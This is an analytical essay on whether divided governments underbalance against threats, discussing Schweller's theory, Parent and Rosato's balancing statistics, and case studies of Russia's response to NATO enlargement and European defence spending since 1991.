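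It also leaves out the other half of Resnick's objection, the success of Britain and the United States. Schweller could reply that the sea protected both countries while they argued, and that Britain's slow start in the 1930s is his main example of underbalancing. He could also question whether they were less coherent, though Resnick has separate doubts about how anyone would code coherence. Geography surely helped, but political disputes did not prevent Britain and the United States from raising enormous resources, and more authoritarian states had fiscal trouble too. Germany paid for its 1913 army law with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes, and Stevenson thinks another round of spending would have been harder for Germany and Austria-Hungary than for France, Russia or Britain.

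United leaders can be wrong. A dictator can get elite consensus by silencing everyone who disagrees, which makes it easier to raise an army but also removes the people most likely to point out a mistake. In Paraguay, nobody could overrule López about Argentina.

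## How often great powers fail to balance, and whether the theory can be tested

Case studies of a few chosen countries, such as Paraguay and France, can't show how often threatened states do too little. If great powers nearly always respond to their rivals, Schweller has explained a rare exception, but if they often fail to, one of structural realism's main predictions is wrong. In *Balancing in Neorealism*, the political scientists Parent and Rosato (2015) tried to count how often great powers respond.

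### Parent and Rosato's count

Parent and Rosato defend structural realism, but they think earlier realists paid too much attention to alliances. A state that can't rely on anyone else, including allies, has to build up its own forces. They therefore expected great powers to balance internally routinely, and externally only when a war forced them to.

They counted two activities as internal balancing. The first was arming in response to rivals' arming, which they tested by checking whether a great power kept an effective balance of military capabilities with its relevant competitors. The second was imitating rivals' successful military practices, which they tested by checking whether the power promptly copied the major military innovations of the period. They applied these tests to the great powers from 1816 to 1990, instead of picking famous successes or failures.

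In a 2018 exchange of letters with Fiammenghi and others, Parent and Rosato report that over 174 years, great powers responded promptly to others' buildups and innovations about 80 per cent of the time. They count only six clear cases of external balancing in that period, five of them in wartime.

Armies can grow at the same time without any government responding to another. In the nineteenth century, rising populations and tax revenues would have enlarged most of them anyway. Parent and Rosato therefore added case studies, which they say show governments arming because they feared increasingly capable rivals. Stevenson's account of the French and German army laws before 1914 fits their claim well.

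How often great powers fail to balance depends a good deal on what counts as a prompt response. In the 1930s Britain rearmed fairly promptly in the air but five years late on land, so a single verdict on its response would hide what went wrong.

The finding on alliances rests on an even stricter standard. France and Russia allied against Germany in the 1890s, and the United States, Britain and France founded NATO against the Soviet Union in 1949. Both alliances were formed in peacetime, so at least one of them can't be among the six cases. The starting date also excludes the coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon, which are among the best-known examples of external balancing. *Dangerous balances, 1816–1989* (2002), a study of wars between great powers over almost the same period, finds that great powers generally did use alliances to restrain stronger states. The two studies address different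 questions, but the evidence that external balancing is rare looks much weaker than the evidence for the 80 per cent figure.

### What the figure leaves out

Parent and Rosato conclude that, for great-power balancing, "one could dispense with domestic variables" and still explain most of the record. If so, domestic politics matters only in the remaining fifth of cases. Schweller's theory may not explain all of those, because some of the powers that failed to respond may have lacked the means, misread the threat or had good reason to rely on an ally.

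A failure rate of one in five is still high for something so dangerous. If each response were independent, a great power that faced five buildups would have about a two-in-three chance of failing to balance against at least one. Failures probably cluster in particular countries, which would make the risk higher for some than for others. One failure can also matter more than many successes, as it did in the 1930s.

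A prompt response may also be too small. Norland, the invented country that needs four more army divisions to hold its border, could add two within a year and lose the war. Imitation can fail too. Linde Desmaele argues in *Forum* (Meibauer, Desmaele and colleagues, 2020) that states add foreign practices to existing institutions, whose staff have their own interests to protect, so the copy differs from the original. Modern weapons may be harder to copy than older ones. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) describes research that contradicts the usual realist assumption that military technology spreads fairly smoothly among great powers. If that research is right, a rate based mostly on rifles, railways and battleships could overstate how well states will keep up in future.

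The most serious limitation is that a state must be unusually good at extraction to be a great power. In the late nineteenth century China had about ten times as many people as Japan, but Japan copied European armies and navies far more successfully, defeated China in 1895 and became a great power. A study of great powers includes Japan from about that point and leaves out China's failure. Parent and Rosato's 80 per cent figure may therefore partly measure the domestic strength that Schweller says balancing requires.

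The theory also can't be applied to smaller states. Scholars have usually assumed that the international system explains small states' policies better than domestic politics does, but Elman (1995) challenges this view in *The Foreign Policies of Small States*. *What drives interstate balancing?*, a working paper from the German research institute GIGA, supports Elman. It follows the weaker side in 18 violent territorial disputes, mostly between countries that were not great powers, and finds that domestic factors often predicted the size of the response better than the power gap did. For example, states with stronger governments devoted more of their economies to the military.

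That example is less convincing than it sounds, because the analysis measures a government's strength by its consumption spending as a share of GDP, which includes most of the defence budget. A country that spends heavily on its army will therefore tend to look as if it has a strong government. The choice of cases is better. The disputes had to involve a formal claim to territory and at least one clash with a hundred or more deaths, so the threats were real, and the countries were not chosen for having responded badly.

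### Could the theory be wrong?

Resnick, who also objected that the most coherent states in Schweller's book came to ruin, complained that the book lacks clear rules for coding its variables. His example is the Cold War, when American leaders agreed for forty years that they had to contain the Soviet Union but fought bitterly over Vietnam, arms control and how dangerous the Soviets were. One scholar could code this as consensus and another as division, and both could then explain whatever the United States did.

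Sok's list of questions about elite consensus helps a little, because a researcher can use it to record that American elites agreed there was a threat and disagreed about the remedy. But the researcher still has to decide how much disagreement is too much, and one who already knows that the country underbalanced will be tempted to decide that there was too much.

The number of variables adds to the temptation, since Schweller proposes four domestic causes and five causal schemes. Suppose that each cause is unfavourable in 40 per cent of countries, independently of the others. Only 13 per cent of countries would then have none of the four problems, and the other 87 per cent would have at least one that might explain a weak response. A scholar looking for a domestic explanation of underbalancing would nearly always find one, even if domestic politics had no effect. In reality the four problems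 tend to occur together, so the share with at least one would be lower, but still large.

The schemes offer some protection against this because each one specifies an order of events. If social divisions split the cabinet, the minutes should show ministers disagreeing after those divisions appeared. Minutes showing that ministers willingly agreed to do nothing would count against that scheme, but not against the theory as a whole, as long as its defenders can pick another scheme after reading the minutes.

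Choosing cases because they are known failures causes a separate problem. Imagine 100 serious threats, 20 of which led to underbalancing, and suppose that elites were divided in 16 of those 20 failures. That looks like strong support for Schweller. But it is compatible with two very different worlds:

| | Failures among divided elites | Failures among united elites |
|---|---|---|
| Division has no effect | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
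| Division has a large effect | 16 of 32 (50%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The two worlds differ only in the 80 successes, which few people write books about, so someone who studied only the 20 failures could not tell the worlds apart.

Schweller can fairly reply that failures are a sensible place to start for learning how underbalancing happens, and that the book includes one success, France after 1898. But one success is too few to estimate how often divided states balance well.

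Hindsight affects which cases scholars count, because the best evidence that an aggressor could not be appeased is usually the war that followed. This removes cases from both sides of the comparison. When a state does little and its neighbour never attacks, scholars tend to conclude that there was no great danger, so they classify a lucky escape as nonbalancing. They may also classify successful balancing as overbalancing, because a neighbour deterred by a heavy arms build-up can look harmless afterwards.

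The obvious remedy is to rely on what officials wrote at the time, as one can with the British committee of 1934. This is imperfect because historians using the same archives still disagree about whether Chamberlain was buying time. But they disagree much less about what his military advisers told him, which is enough to judge whether a government had a serious warning.

### The dispute over neoclassical realism

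Some critics think that better coding can't fix the theory because the approach behind it is confused. Legro and Moravcsik (1999) made this charge in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, five years before Schweller's article on underbalancing, and criticized his earlier work among others'. They thought a theory should be called realist only if it assumed that states act as rational units, that their goals conflict and don't vary, and that material resources decide who prevails. Under these assumptions, two states in the same strategic position should extract about the same share of their resources, whereas Schweller's theory tries to explain why they don't.

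In an exchange with critics including Wohlforth, Legro and Moravcsik explained that they objected to presenting the combination of domestic and international causes as a success for realism, not to the combination itself. If realism predicts balancing, then failures to balance are "anomalies that must be explained by other theories". They called one of those theories liberalism, which in this field means explaining foreign policy by what groups within a society want. Even if this objection is right, Schweller could still be correct that divided elites cause underbalancing, and his mistake would be calling that explanation realist.

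Rathbun's 2008 defence of the label is probably the best. Rathbun argued that the international system sets a standard for what a state in a given position ought to do, and that domestic politics and ideas generally explain why some states depart from it. Underbalancing and overbalancing are mistakes of this kind. Rathbun warned against using domestic politics merely to explain whatever the structural theory fails to predict, and denied that domestic explanations belong only to liberals.

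*Kenneth Waltz, Adam Smith and the Limits of Science* casts more doubt on whether the approach fits with structural realism. It argues that neoclassical realists can either record exceptions to Waltz's theory or look for regular patterns in how different kinds of state behave, and that the second option goes further than Waltz would have accepted. Schweller is looking for regular patterns, since he claims that fragmented states in general tend to underbalance.

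An advantage of Rathbun's version is that it can be tested. If underbalancing is a mistake, states that do it should usually suffer for it. France did, but the United States had an army of fewer than 200,000 men in 1939 and was the strongest country in the world six years later. Two oceans and the resistance of other states gave it time to catch up. The penalty for a weak response seems to depend heavily on geography, so a state's survival is poor evidence that it had done enough.

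Narizny (2017), in *On Systemic Paradigms and Domestic Politics*, renewed the attack on neoclassical realism. His own work explains slow rearmament by class conflict, so he clearly thinks domestic politics matters. But he objects that neoclassical realists give priority to international pressure and then bring in domestic causes without a consistent rule for when these should prevail. He considers the approach incoherent and likely to lead researchers into errors of method, and he recommends that they abandon it.

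Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman defended the theory in the letters by Fiammenghi and colleagues, writing that leaders put the state's survival first but may temporarily sacrifice some security when they are in immediate danger of losing power, if they believe the damage will not be too great. Narizny asked what "immediate" means. A British government can fall at any time, an American president faces congressional elections every two years, and dictators always face the risk of coups and uprisings. He thought no behaviour could contradict the rule if the danger can be two weeks or two years away and the acceptable damage is whatever the leader believes it to be.

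Narizny is right about this, and Schweller's concept of regime vulnerability is vague in the same way. A researcher could fix the problem by defining a vulnerable government as one with an election due within a year and a lead of less than five points in the polls. The definition would be somewhat arbitrary, but evidence could then show the theory to be wrong.

The three defenders also argued that liberals can't explain why very different states sometimes act alike. For example, Australia, France, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia all joined the American "war on terror" after the attacks of September 2001. Narizny replied that the United States only had to persuade Australia, but had to give Pakistan enormous amounts of aid. This is a good reply, and it applies to balancing too. If two countries both raise their defence budgets by a tenth after a threat appears, but one does so within a month and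 the other only after an ally has pleaded for three years, their domestic politics differ greatly despite the equal increases.

In the same letters, Parent and Rosato argued against Narizny that their 80 per cent figure leaves neoclassical realists with only a few anomalies to explain. Narizny answered that the figure concerns how states respond to threats, while liberals also want to know how states come to define their interests and why some try to expand. He is right, but his answer concedes much of their point about balancing.

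Since then the approach has kept growing. Meibauer and colleagues, all self-described neoclassical realists, list domestic factors that various authors have used, including regime type, public opinion, media pressure, culture, identity and leaders' beliefs. They disagree among themselves about whether the approach should aim at testable predictions at all. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, suggests that scholars study balancing as a subject in its own right instead of treating it as a realist topic. This seems sensible, because whether a divided cabinet buys fewer tanks doesn't depend on whether Schweller is a realist.

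### A test the theory could fail

A fair test of the theory would start with threats rather than failures to balance. Researchers could list every case since 1816 in which a state's rival raised its military strength by at least a quarter within five years. Two states would count as rivals only if they had an open territorial dispute or had fought each other in the previous generation. The list would include small states and threats that came to nothing.

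One team would read only what each government's own officials wrote in those five years, to decide whether the government had good reason to think its rival dangerous and unlikely to settle for concessions, and whether its own efforts were needed. They would also note what its military advisers asked for. A government that delivered less than half of what they requested within three years would count as underbalancing. Military advisers often ask for too much, so the researchers should repeat the analysis with a different measure, such as whether the state kept up with its rival's growth.

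A second team, without knowing how any government responded, would rate each country's social cohesion, elite cohesion and regime vulnerability in the year before the buildup began. They would use evidence unrelated to the foreign threat, such as tax evasion, separatist violence, how long cabinets lasted and how parties voted on schools or land. Two team members would rate every country separately. If they often disagreed, Resnick's objection would be correct and the test would have to stop.

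Elite consensus concerns the threat itself, so the second team would have to judge it differently, using cabinet papers and private letters with the final decisions removed. The team would also assign each case to one of Schweller's five schemes, or to none, before anyone saw the results, so that nobody could later move a case to a different scheme.

Schweller's theory predicts that the most divided countries will fail most often. If 40 of the 200 governments underbalanced, matching Parent and Rosato's failure rate, the 50 most divided countries might account for 18 of the failures and the 50 most united for five. That gap would strongly support the theory if it held among countries with similar wealth, similar allies and equally clear warnings. If each group had about ten failures, the theory would be wrong as a general account of underbalancing, even if it fitted France in the 1930s well.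 The theory would also be in doubt if divided countries failed more often even though their leaders had agreed on what to do and had been able to pay for it, because something other than Schweller's mechanism would be causing the failures.

The test could miss a small effect. With 50 countries in each group, a difference of 13 failures in one and 7 in another could easily be chance. But Schweller expects extreme fragmentation to nearly paralyse a state, and an effect that large should be visible in 200 cases. Collecting the cases would be slow, mainly because the cabinet papers of many small states are lost or closed, and the most fragmented governments probably kept the worst records.

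## Russia in the 1990s and the enlargement of NATO

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO on 12 March 1999. All three had been Soviet allies ten years earlier, and Russian leaders had protested against their admission since 1993. But Russia did not rebuild its army or find an ally to help it resist NATO, and its forces shrank by more than half over the decade. Schweller's theory can explain this, since Russia had quarrelling leaders, an insecure president and a government that could not collect its taxes. But Russia may also have held back because it was poor, because its thousands of nuclear warheads already protected it, or because its leaders never expected NATO to attack.

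### A smaller army and a divided government

By official figures, Russian output was about 40 per cent lower in 1998 than in 1991, though the true fall was probably smaller because many firms hid what they produced. Most of the fall came early, and by 1993 the economy had already shrunk by more than 20 per cent (Easter 2002, *Politics of Revenue Extraction in Post-Communist States*).

Estimates vary, but most show that Russian military spending fell by well over half between 1992 and 1998, more steeply than output. The armed forces shrank from about 2.7 million people in 1992 to about 1.2 million in 1999. Some of these cuts were deliberate, since Russia no longer had to garrison Eastern Europe, but the government could hardly afford even to bring its soldiers home. When President Boris Yeltsin met Bill Clinton in 1993, he asked for American help in housing demobilised officers, according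 to *The First Six Months of Clinton-Russian Relations* (2023) by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

Yeltsin was also fighting his own parliament, which narrowly failed to impeach him in March 1993, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. In September he dissolved parliament, which the constitution did not allow, and the deputies voted to remove him. Their armed supporters attacked the Moscow television centre, and on 4 October army tanks shelled the parliament building. About 150 people died. A new constitution gave the president control of foreign policy, but in the December elections an ultranationalist party won the largest share of the party vote.

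A year later Yeltsin sent the army into Chechnya, a republic in the south that had declared independence. His defence minister had boasted that one regiment of paratroopers could take the capital, Grozny, in two hours. It took the army about two months, using units that commanders had assembled from all over the country and that had never trained together. In August 1996 Chechen fighters recaptured the city, and Russia agreed to withdraw, although it had more than a million people in uniform and the guerrillas numbered only several thousand.

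The war in Chechnya made conscription very unpopular. Russia had lengthened service from 18 months to two years in 1995, but on 16 May 1996, a month before the presidential election, Yeltsin decreed that conscription would end by the spring of 2000. RFE/RL reported at the time that the decree seemed designed to help his campaign. He won, and conscription continued. As Schweller's theory predicts, a vulnerable leader publicly promised to give up a means of extracting resources from society in order to stay in office, though voters were thinking of Chechnya, not NATO.

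### Poor, or unable to collect?

A poor state and an incapable one can both end up with an empty treasury. If poverty was the problem, there was little for Russia to tax. If incapacity was the problem, the money existed but the government could not get hold of it. Aitken (2001), in *Falling Tax Compliance and the Rise of the Virtual Budget in Russia*, separated the two by comparing the federal taxes that officials assessed with the amount firms paid in cash. The first two columns of figures are percentages of gross domestic product (GDP):

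| Year | Taxes assessed | Paid in cash | Share paid in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 15.3 | 13.7 | 90% |
| 1994 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 89% |
| 1995 | 13.4 | 10.8 | 80% |
| 1996 | 13.6 | 8.9 | 65% |
| 1997 | 13.9 | 9.4 | 68% |

From 1994 to 1996 assessed taxes rose slightly as a share of the economy, while cash payments fell by more than a fifth. The authorities knew about these taxes, and the firms had confirmed that they owed them. The economy's decline cannot explain the difference, and neither can Russia's notorious tax evasion, because a firm that hides its income also lowers its assessment.

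Aitken traces the problem to how the government financed its deficit. Until 1994 it covered much of the deficit by printing money. In 1995 it mostly stopped doing so to bring down inflation, but it did not cut spending enough and fell behind on its bills. To clear the unpaid bills, it let suppliers cancel their tax debts against what it owed them. Firms could sell these claims to each other, so even a firm that sold nothing to the state could gain by withholding its taxes and waiting for the next round of cancellations. Among the 210 largest tax debtors, less than 8 per cent of payments to the federal budget in 1996 and early 1997 were in cash.

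If firms had paid all their taxes in cash in 1996, the federal government's cash revenue would have been 50 per cent higher. The gap, 4.7 per cent of GDP, was roughly the size of the whole defence budget. About two-thirds of it consisted of debts the government had cancelled as payment for goods it had already received, but it could not use cancelled debts to pay soldiers.

Some of the debtors had money. The gas monopoly Gazprom reported profits of $17.1 billion for 1995, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Is Russia Winning the War Against Tax Evasion?*, yet three of its subsidiaries were among the country's seven largest tax debtors. The prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, had once run the company. In mid-1998, when the government was close to bankruptcy, the tax service began seizing the subsidiaries' assets. Gazprom's political allies objected, and the government settled for part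 of the current taxes in cash. Gazprom had a partial excuse, because its Russian customers were not paying their gas bills either.

Regional governors were just as hard to deal with. In the early 1990s, several of the richer regions won better terms from Moscow by withholding taxes. Eventually more than half of the 89 regions negotiated their own deals. Easter reports a finance ministry estimate that negotiated tax privileges were costing the state nearly $30 billion a year by 1997.

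Comparisons with other countries also suggest that poverty was not the whole problem. In 1995 all levels of government collected 25 per cent of GDP in Russia, 36 per cent in Bulgaria and 45 per cent in Poland, according to The Moscow Times' *Tax Shortfall Threatens Budget*. Bulgaria was no richer than Russia and had no oil to tax. Petroleum revenue in Russia and three of its neighbours averaged about 4.5 per cent of GDP, against 10 to 30 per cent in other oil producers, according to Gray's *Energy Tax Reform in Russia and Other Former Soviet Union Countries* (1998). That comparison is less fair than the Bulgarian one, since oil makes up far more of the economy in a country like Kuwait than in Russia.

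One explanation for the unpaid taxes is that many firms had no cash. In a government commission's sample of large tax debtors, 57 per cent received less than a fifth of their revenue in money and the rest in barter and promissory notes. Aitken suspects that some of them arranged to be paid this way so that there would be no cash to seize. *Federal Tax Arrears in Russia* offers a better test, because it compares regions whose firms were equally short of cash. It finds that the shortage explains a large part of the arrears, but that at any given level of cash, arrears grew faster where the governor was more popular or had a stronger bargaining position with Moscow. Treisman (1999), in *Russia's Tax Crisis*, likewise attributes part of the fall in revenue to economic dislocation and tax changes, and a sizeable remainder to worsening tax administration. He blames the bad incentives created by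 the way the centre and the regions shared revenue.

Poverty limited how much revenue Russia could raise, and political weakness kept actual revenue well below that limit. The government borrowed to cover the shortfall, mostly through short-term bonds at very high interest. On 17 August 1998 it devalued the rouble and defaulted on its domestic debt.

Even a stronger state might not have bought tanks, because the government was months behind on pensions and wages and would probably have spent any extra money on those first.

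### Protests and a postponement

Yeltsin at first accepted NATO enlargement. In August 1993 he told Poland's president, Lech Wałęsa, that he understood the Polish wish to join. But three weeks later he wrote to Clinton that even moderate Russians would see enlargement as an attempt to isolate their country.

The United States responded with the Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation open to all the former communist states, including Russia. Secretary of State Warren Christopher explained it to Yeltsin on 22 October, less than three weeks after the shelling of parliament. Yeltsin asked whether this meant partnership and not membership. Christopher said it did, and Yeltsin called the idea a stroke of genius. Christopher then said that the United States would consider membership in the longer term. The National Security Archive's *Russian president led to believe Partnership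 for Peace was alternative to expanded NATO* (2018) includes the cable recording this conversation. In January 1994 Clinton said publicly that the question was no longer whether NATO would take new members but when and how.

In November 1993, Russia's foreign intelligence service, under Yevgeny Primakov, published a report that considered the military consequences of NATO enlargement. It said Russia would have to rethink its defence plans, reorganise its forces, move large numbers of troops and build new bases, all of which would strain the budget. The report shows what Russian officials thought an adequate response would involve, much as the British committee of 1934 did for Germany. It also acknowledged that NATO did not intend to attack.

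In Washington, officials were still arguing about whether to offer a few countries full membership quickly or bring in many by stages. *How to Enlarge NATO* (Sarotte 2019) attributes the faster plan's success to pressure from Central European leaders, Republican victories in the 1994 congressional elections and missteps by Russia. Sarotte's book *Not One Inch* includes among those missteps the bloodshed in Moscow and Chechnya, which made it harder to imagine Russia as a partner. Russia's internal conflicts thus contributed to the enlargement, which Russia then struggled to counter.

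On 1 December 1994 NATO announced a study of how to admit new members. Andrei Kozyrev, the Russian foreign minister, had come to Brussels to sign partnership documents but refused to do so. Four days later Yeltsin told a summit in Budapest, attended by Clinton, that Europe risked a "cold peace". The American ambassador in Moscow thought domestic politics explained much of the outburst. In cables obtained by the National Security Archive (2021), he noted that parties across the Russian political spectrum opposed early enlargement and that critics had called Yeltsin and Kozyrev too compliant towards the West.

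Yeltsin softened his opposition to enlargement when Clinton visited Moscow in May 1995. He still complained that it would mean "nothing but humiliation for Russia", but he admitted that his prospects for the 1996 election were not good. They agreed that NATO would only study enlargement until both of them had run for re-election. In return, Russia would join the Partnership for Peace and tone down its criticism of NATO. Clinton was also thinking about his own election, and told Yeltsin that voters in Wisconsin, Illinois and Ohio wanted enlargement.

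### Loans before the 1996 election

At the start of 1996 Yeltsin was far behind the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov. On 21 February he telephoned Clinton and reminded him of the agreed pause on NATO. Once reassured, he asked Clinton to help raise a planned loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from $9 billion to $13 billion. He said he needed the money for social problems in "this very important pre-election situation", according to the White House record, *The President's Discussion with President Yeltsin on the Russian Election* (1996). Clinton promised to see what he could do. The final loan was $10.2 billion (Goldgeier 2018), so Yeltsin got about a third of the increase he wanted.

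On 7 May Yeltsin was blunter, telling Clinton that he urgently needed $2.5 billion for his campaign, to pay pensions and wages. Only $300 million of IMF money was due before the vote. Clinton said he would check with the IMF and "some of our friends". The White House recorded the call in *Telephone Conversation with Russian President Yeltsin on CTBT, Chechnya, Economics, CFE* (1996). The political scientist James Goldgeier, one of the notetakers, later wrote about the two presidents in *Bill and Boris* (2018). Yeltsin won the second round in July with 54 per cent of the vote.

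Sarotte writes that Clinton was certain Russia could be "bought off". The historian Robert Service, reviewing Sarotte's book, agrees that Clinton knew Russia's economy made a refusal unlikely. The transcripts support a slightly weaker claim. Yeltsin raised NATO and the loan in the same call, but neither president offered one in exchange for the other. The explicit bargain, in May 1995, exchanged a delay in enlargement for Russian participation in the Partnership for Peace. The loans made Yeltsin dependent on the government whose policy he opposed, and he could not easily denounce Clinton in the spring and ask for wage money in the summer. This is close to omnibalancing, since he was relying on a foreign rival to defeat a domestic one.

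### From the Founding Act to Kosovo

With both elections over, Yeltsin had much less to bargain with. According to the White House record, *Morning Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997), he told Clinton at Helsinki in March 1997 that he still thought enlargement a mistake and would sign an agreement with NATO only as a "forced step". He asked for a secret promise that no former Soviet republic would ever join, and when Clinton refused, he asked for one covering the near future. He warned that otherwise the Duma, the lower house of parliament, would attach the condition itself. Clinton replied that Congress would find out about even a secret promise. Both men were using a difficult legislature as a bargaining tool, but it worked better for Clinton, who needed less from the meeting.

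Yeltsin, Clinton and the other NATO leaders signed the Founding Act in Paris on 27 May 1997. It set up a council in which Russia and NATO would consult, but gave Russia no veto. NATO stated that it had no intention, plan or reason to put nuclear weapons in new member states. In July it invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join. In the Russian study *The Importance of the Russia-NATO Founding Act in Russian-American Bilateral Relations*, Markaryan argues that a weakened Russia was forced into concessions that only postponed the conflict.

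Twelve days after the three countries joined, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its repression of the Albanians in Kosovo. The alliance had no authorisation from the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto. Primakov, by then prime minister, was flying to Washington to discuss loans when he heard the bombing was about to start and ordered the plane to turn back. Russia suspended its cooperation with NATO, but it sent Yugoslavia no significant military help, and Chernomyrdin eventually helped persuade the Yugoslav leader to give in.

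In June about 200 Russian soldiers drove from Bosnia to the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, and occupied it before NATO troops arrived. Moscow meant to fly in reinforcements, but Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria refused to let the aircraft use their airspace. The soldiers at the airport ran short of food and water.

### Four explanations for a weak response

Schweller's explanation, a divided elite and a weak state, accounts for Russia's lack of means to resist enlargement better than for its lack of will. Russian politicians disagreed about nearly everything, but they agreed that enlargement was bad. In 1996 a large majority of Duma deputies, from every party, joined a caucus against it. The disagreement was over how to respond. In December 1995 Kozyrev told Christopher that the government contained three schools: one favoured activism and threats, another wanted to ignore NATO, and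 Kozyrev and Yeltsin wanted to cooperate while continuing to object. A month later Yeltsin replaced Kozyrev as foreign minister with the tougher Primakov, but this changed the tone much more than the policy, and Primakov negotiated the Founding Act.

Russia was too poor to match NATO's forces, even if its tax collectors had been honest and its parliament obedient. At Helsinki, Primakov said that Russia could not deactivate warheads faster for technical and financial reasons, and Yeltsin put the cost at $10 billion. A government that could not afford to disarm faster could not have afforded an arms race. But military spending fell faster than output, so the state was also giving its forces a smaller share of the country's output. Poverty also doesn't explain why Russia did so little to find allies, since diplomacy costs little. Yeltsin did announce a "strategic partnership" with China in April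 1996, but two weeks later he told Clinton that he had used the visit to pass on America's wish for better relations with China, which suggests that he was not trying to build a coalition against America.

His conduct in Beijing makes more sense if he did not regard NATO as a military threat. Early in 1997 Primakov wrote to the speaker of the Duma that Russia did not then see enlargement as a military threat but as the creation of new dividing lines in Europe. This is good evidence because Primakov was arguing against enlargement and had no reason to play down the danger. After the Helsinki summit, RFE/RL (1997) reported that Yeltsin feared a build-up of Western combat forces near Russia's borders, but his statement is weaker evidence because he was speaking for a Russian audience. Russian leaders may have seen no threat partly because they could have done little about one, but the intelligence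 report of 1993 counts against this, since it addressed the costs directly and still found no intention to attack.

Nuclear weapons made it safer to let the army decline. In November 1993 Russia dropped the Soviet promise never to use them first. It kept developing a new long-range missile, the Topol-M, while conventional units lacked fuel and training. In 1997 Yeltsin made the commander of the missile forces defence minister. If Russia had merely been too poor or too disorganised to arm, all its forces would probably have declined about equally. But relying on nuclear weapons was also cheaper, so this explanation depends partly on poverty.

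The war over Kosovo helps to separate the explanations, because it changed Russian perceptions within weeks but left the treasury and the army as they were. If Russia had been inactive only because it saw no threat, it should now have begun to rearm seriously. Instead it sent 200 men to an airport and held an exercise, Zapad-99, in which its conventional forces failed to stop a simulated Western attack and it resorted to simulated nuclear strikes. The lack of a perceived threat probably mattered most until 1999, but after Kosovo the lack of means became the tighter limit. Spending and tax collection improved soon afterwards, but by then the oil price had risen, the cheaper rouble had revived industry and Vladimir Putin was bringing the governors and companies under control, so the recovery can't show how much each obstacle had mattered.

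### Was NATO a threat?

A state underbalances only if it faces a dangerous aggressor that no concession would satisfy, and Russians and Westerners still disagree about whether NATO was dangerous to Russia at all.

Russia had a better case against enlargement than many Western officials acknowledged. The strongest alliance in the world was moving towards its border, although Western leaders had verbally assured the Soviet Union in 1990 that this would not happen. In 1996 the State Department called complaints about this "specious", correctly noting that the treaty on German unification contained nothing about other countries, but several leaders had given broader assurances. The Kosovo war then showed that NATO would attack a country that had not attacked any of its members. Enlargement also directly hindered Russia's military at Pristina, because a new member closed its airspace to Russian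 troops.

Central Europeans asked to join NATO because they feared Russia, and Wałęsa told Clinton that Russia held a pen in one hand and a grenade in the other. The United States had withdrawn about two-thirds of its troops from Europe since the Cold War. Clinton argued at Helsinki that a secret limit on enlargement would show the world that NATO was still organised against Russia. War on the Rocks' *Promises Made, Promises Broken?* observes that many Russian elites have revived the story of a broken promise not to enlarge NATO when it was politically convenient, including to justify invading Ukraine. Sarotte argues that enlargement was a justifiable response to the new democracies' requests, but that the way NATO did it drew a new line across Europe and left countries such as Ukraine on the wrong side.

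A broken assurance is a reason for distrust, but it is not evidence of a plan to conquer. Even Russia's complaints were mostly about exclusion, lost influence and what NATO might do later. Russia's restraint before 1999 was therefore nonbalancing rather than underbalancing, a judgement that Kosovo makes less certain but does not reverse. Russia in the 1990s is a better example of the weakness that can cause underbalancing. If a real aggressor had appeared in 1996, the government would have had to fund its defence through a tax system in which firms withheld a third of the cash they owed.

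## European defence spending and reliance on the United States since 1991

Russia in the 1990s was too weak to threaten most NATO members, so they cut their forces as well. Politicians called the savings the peace dividend. The next table gives defence spending as a percentage of GDP. The figures for 1990 and 2000 are approximate, and those for 2014 and 2021 come from NATO (2025). The 2026 figures for Poland and the Baltic states are NATO estimates taken from *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian think tank. An asterisk marks a 2025 figure reported by DW or Army Technology.

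| Country | 1990 | 2000 | 2014 | 2021 | 2026 | First at 2% from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 2.3* | Already there |
| France | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2.0* | 2024 |
| Germany | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.16 | 1.43 | 2.4* | 2024 |
| Italy | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.13 | 1.52 | 2.0* | 2025 |
| Spain | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 2.0* | 2025 |
| Poland | – | 1.8 | 1.86 | 2.19 | 4.7 | 2015 |
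| Estonia | – | – | 1.90 | 2.02 | 5.1 | 2016 |
| Latvia | – | – | 0.97 | 2.16 | 4.9 | 2018 |
| Lithuania | – | – | 0.88 | 1.95 | 5.3 | 2020 |

The armies shrank too, partly because France, Spain, Italy and eventually Germany stopped conscripting. These are military personnel in thousands, again with approximate figures for 1990 and 2000:

| Country | 1990 | 2000 | 2014 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
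| Britain | 310 | 220 | 169 | 148 | 138 |
| France | 550 | 390 | 207 | 208 | 205 |
| Germany | 545 | 320 | 179 | 184 | 186 |
| Italy | 490 | 380 | 184 | 170 | 171 |
| Spain | 260 | 145 | 122 | 119 | 117 |
| Poland | – | 190 | 99 | 167 | 216 |
| Baltic states | – | – | 20 | 28 | 34 |

The older French and Italian totals include roughly 100,000 military police each, so those two armies shrank less than their totals in the table. Poland's total jumped by about 50,000 in 2021, probably because Poland changed whom it counted.

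Heavy equipment declined even faster. Britain and France each had well over 1,000 tanks in Europe in 1990 and little more than 200 by 2021. The Netherlands disbanded its last tank battalions in 2011. Some countries kept their soldiers but bought very little equipment for them. In 2014 Belgium spent 78 per cent of its defence budget on personnel and less than 4 per cent on equipment.

### Georgia, the euro crisis and Crimea

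NATO defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence, but most ignored the guideline. In August 2008 Russia defeated Georgia in five days and recognised two of its breakaway regions as independent states. NATO suspended meetings of its council with Russia but resumed them the following year. In 2011 France signed a contract to build two helicopter carriers for the Russian navy, and it did not cancel the contract until 2015. The deal suggests that the French government did not see Russia as a likely enemy when it signed.

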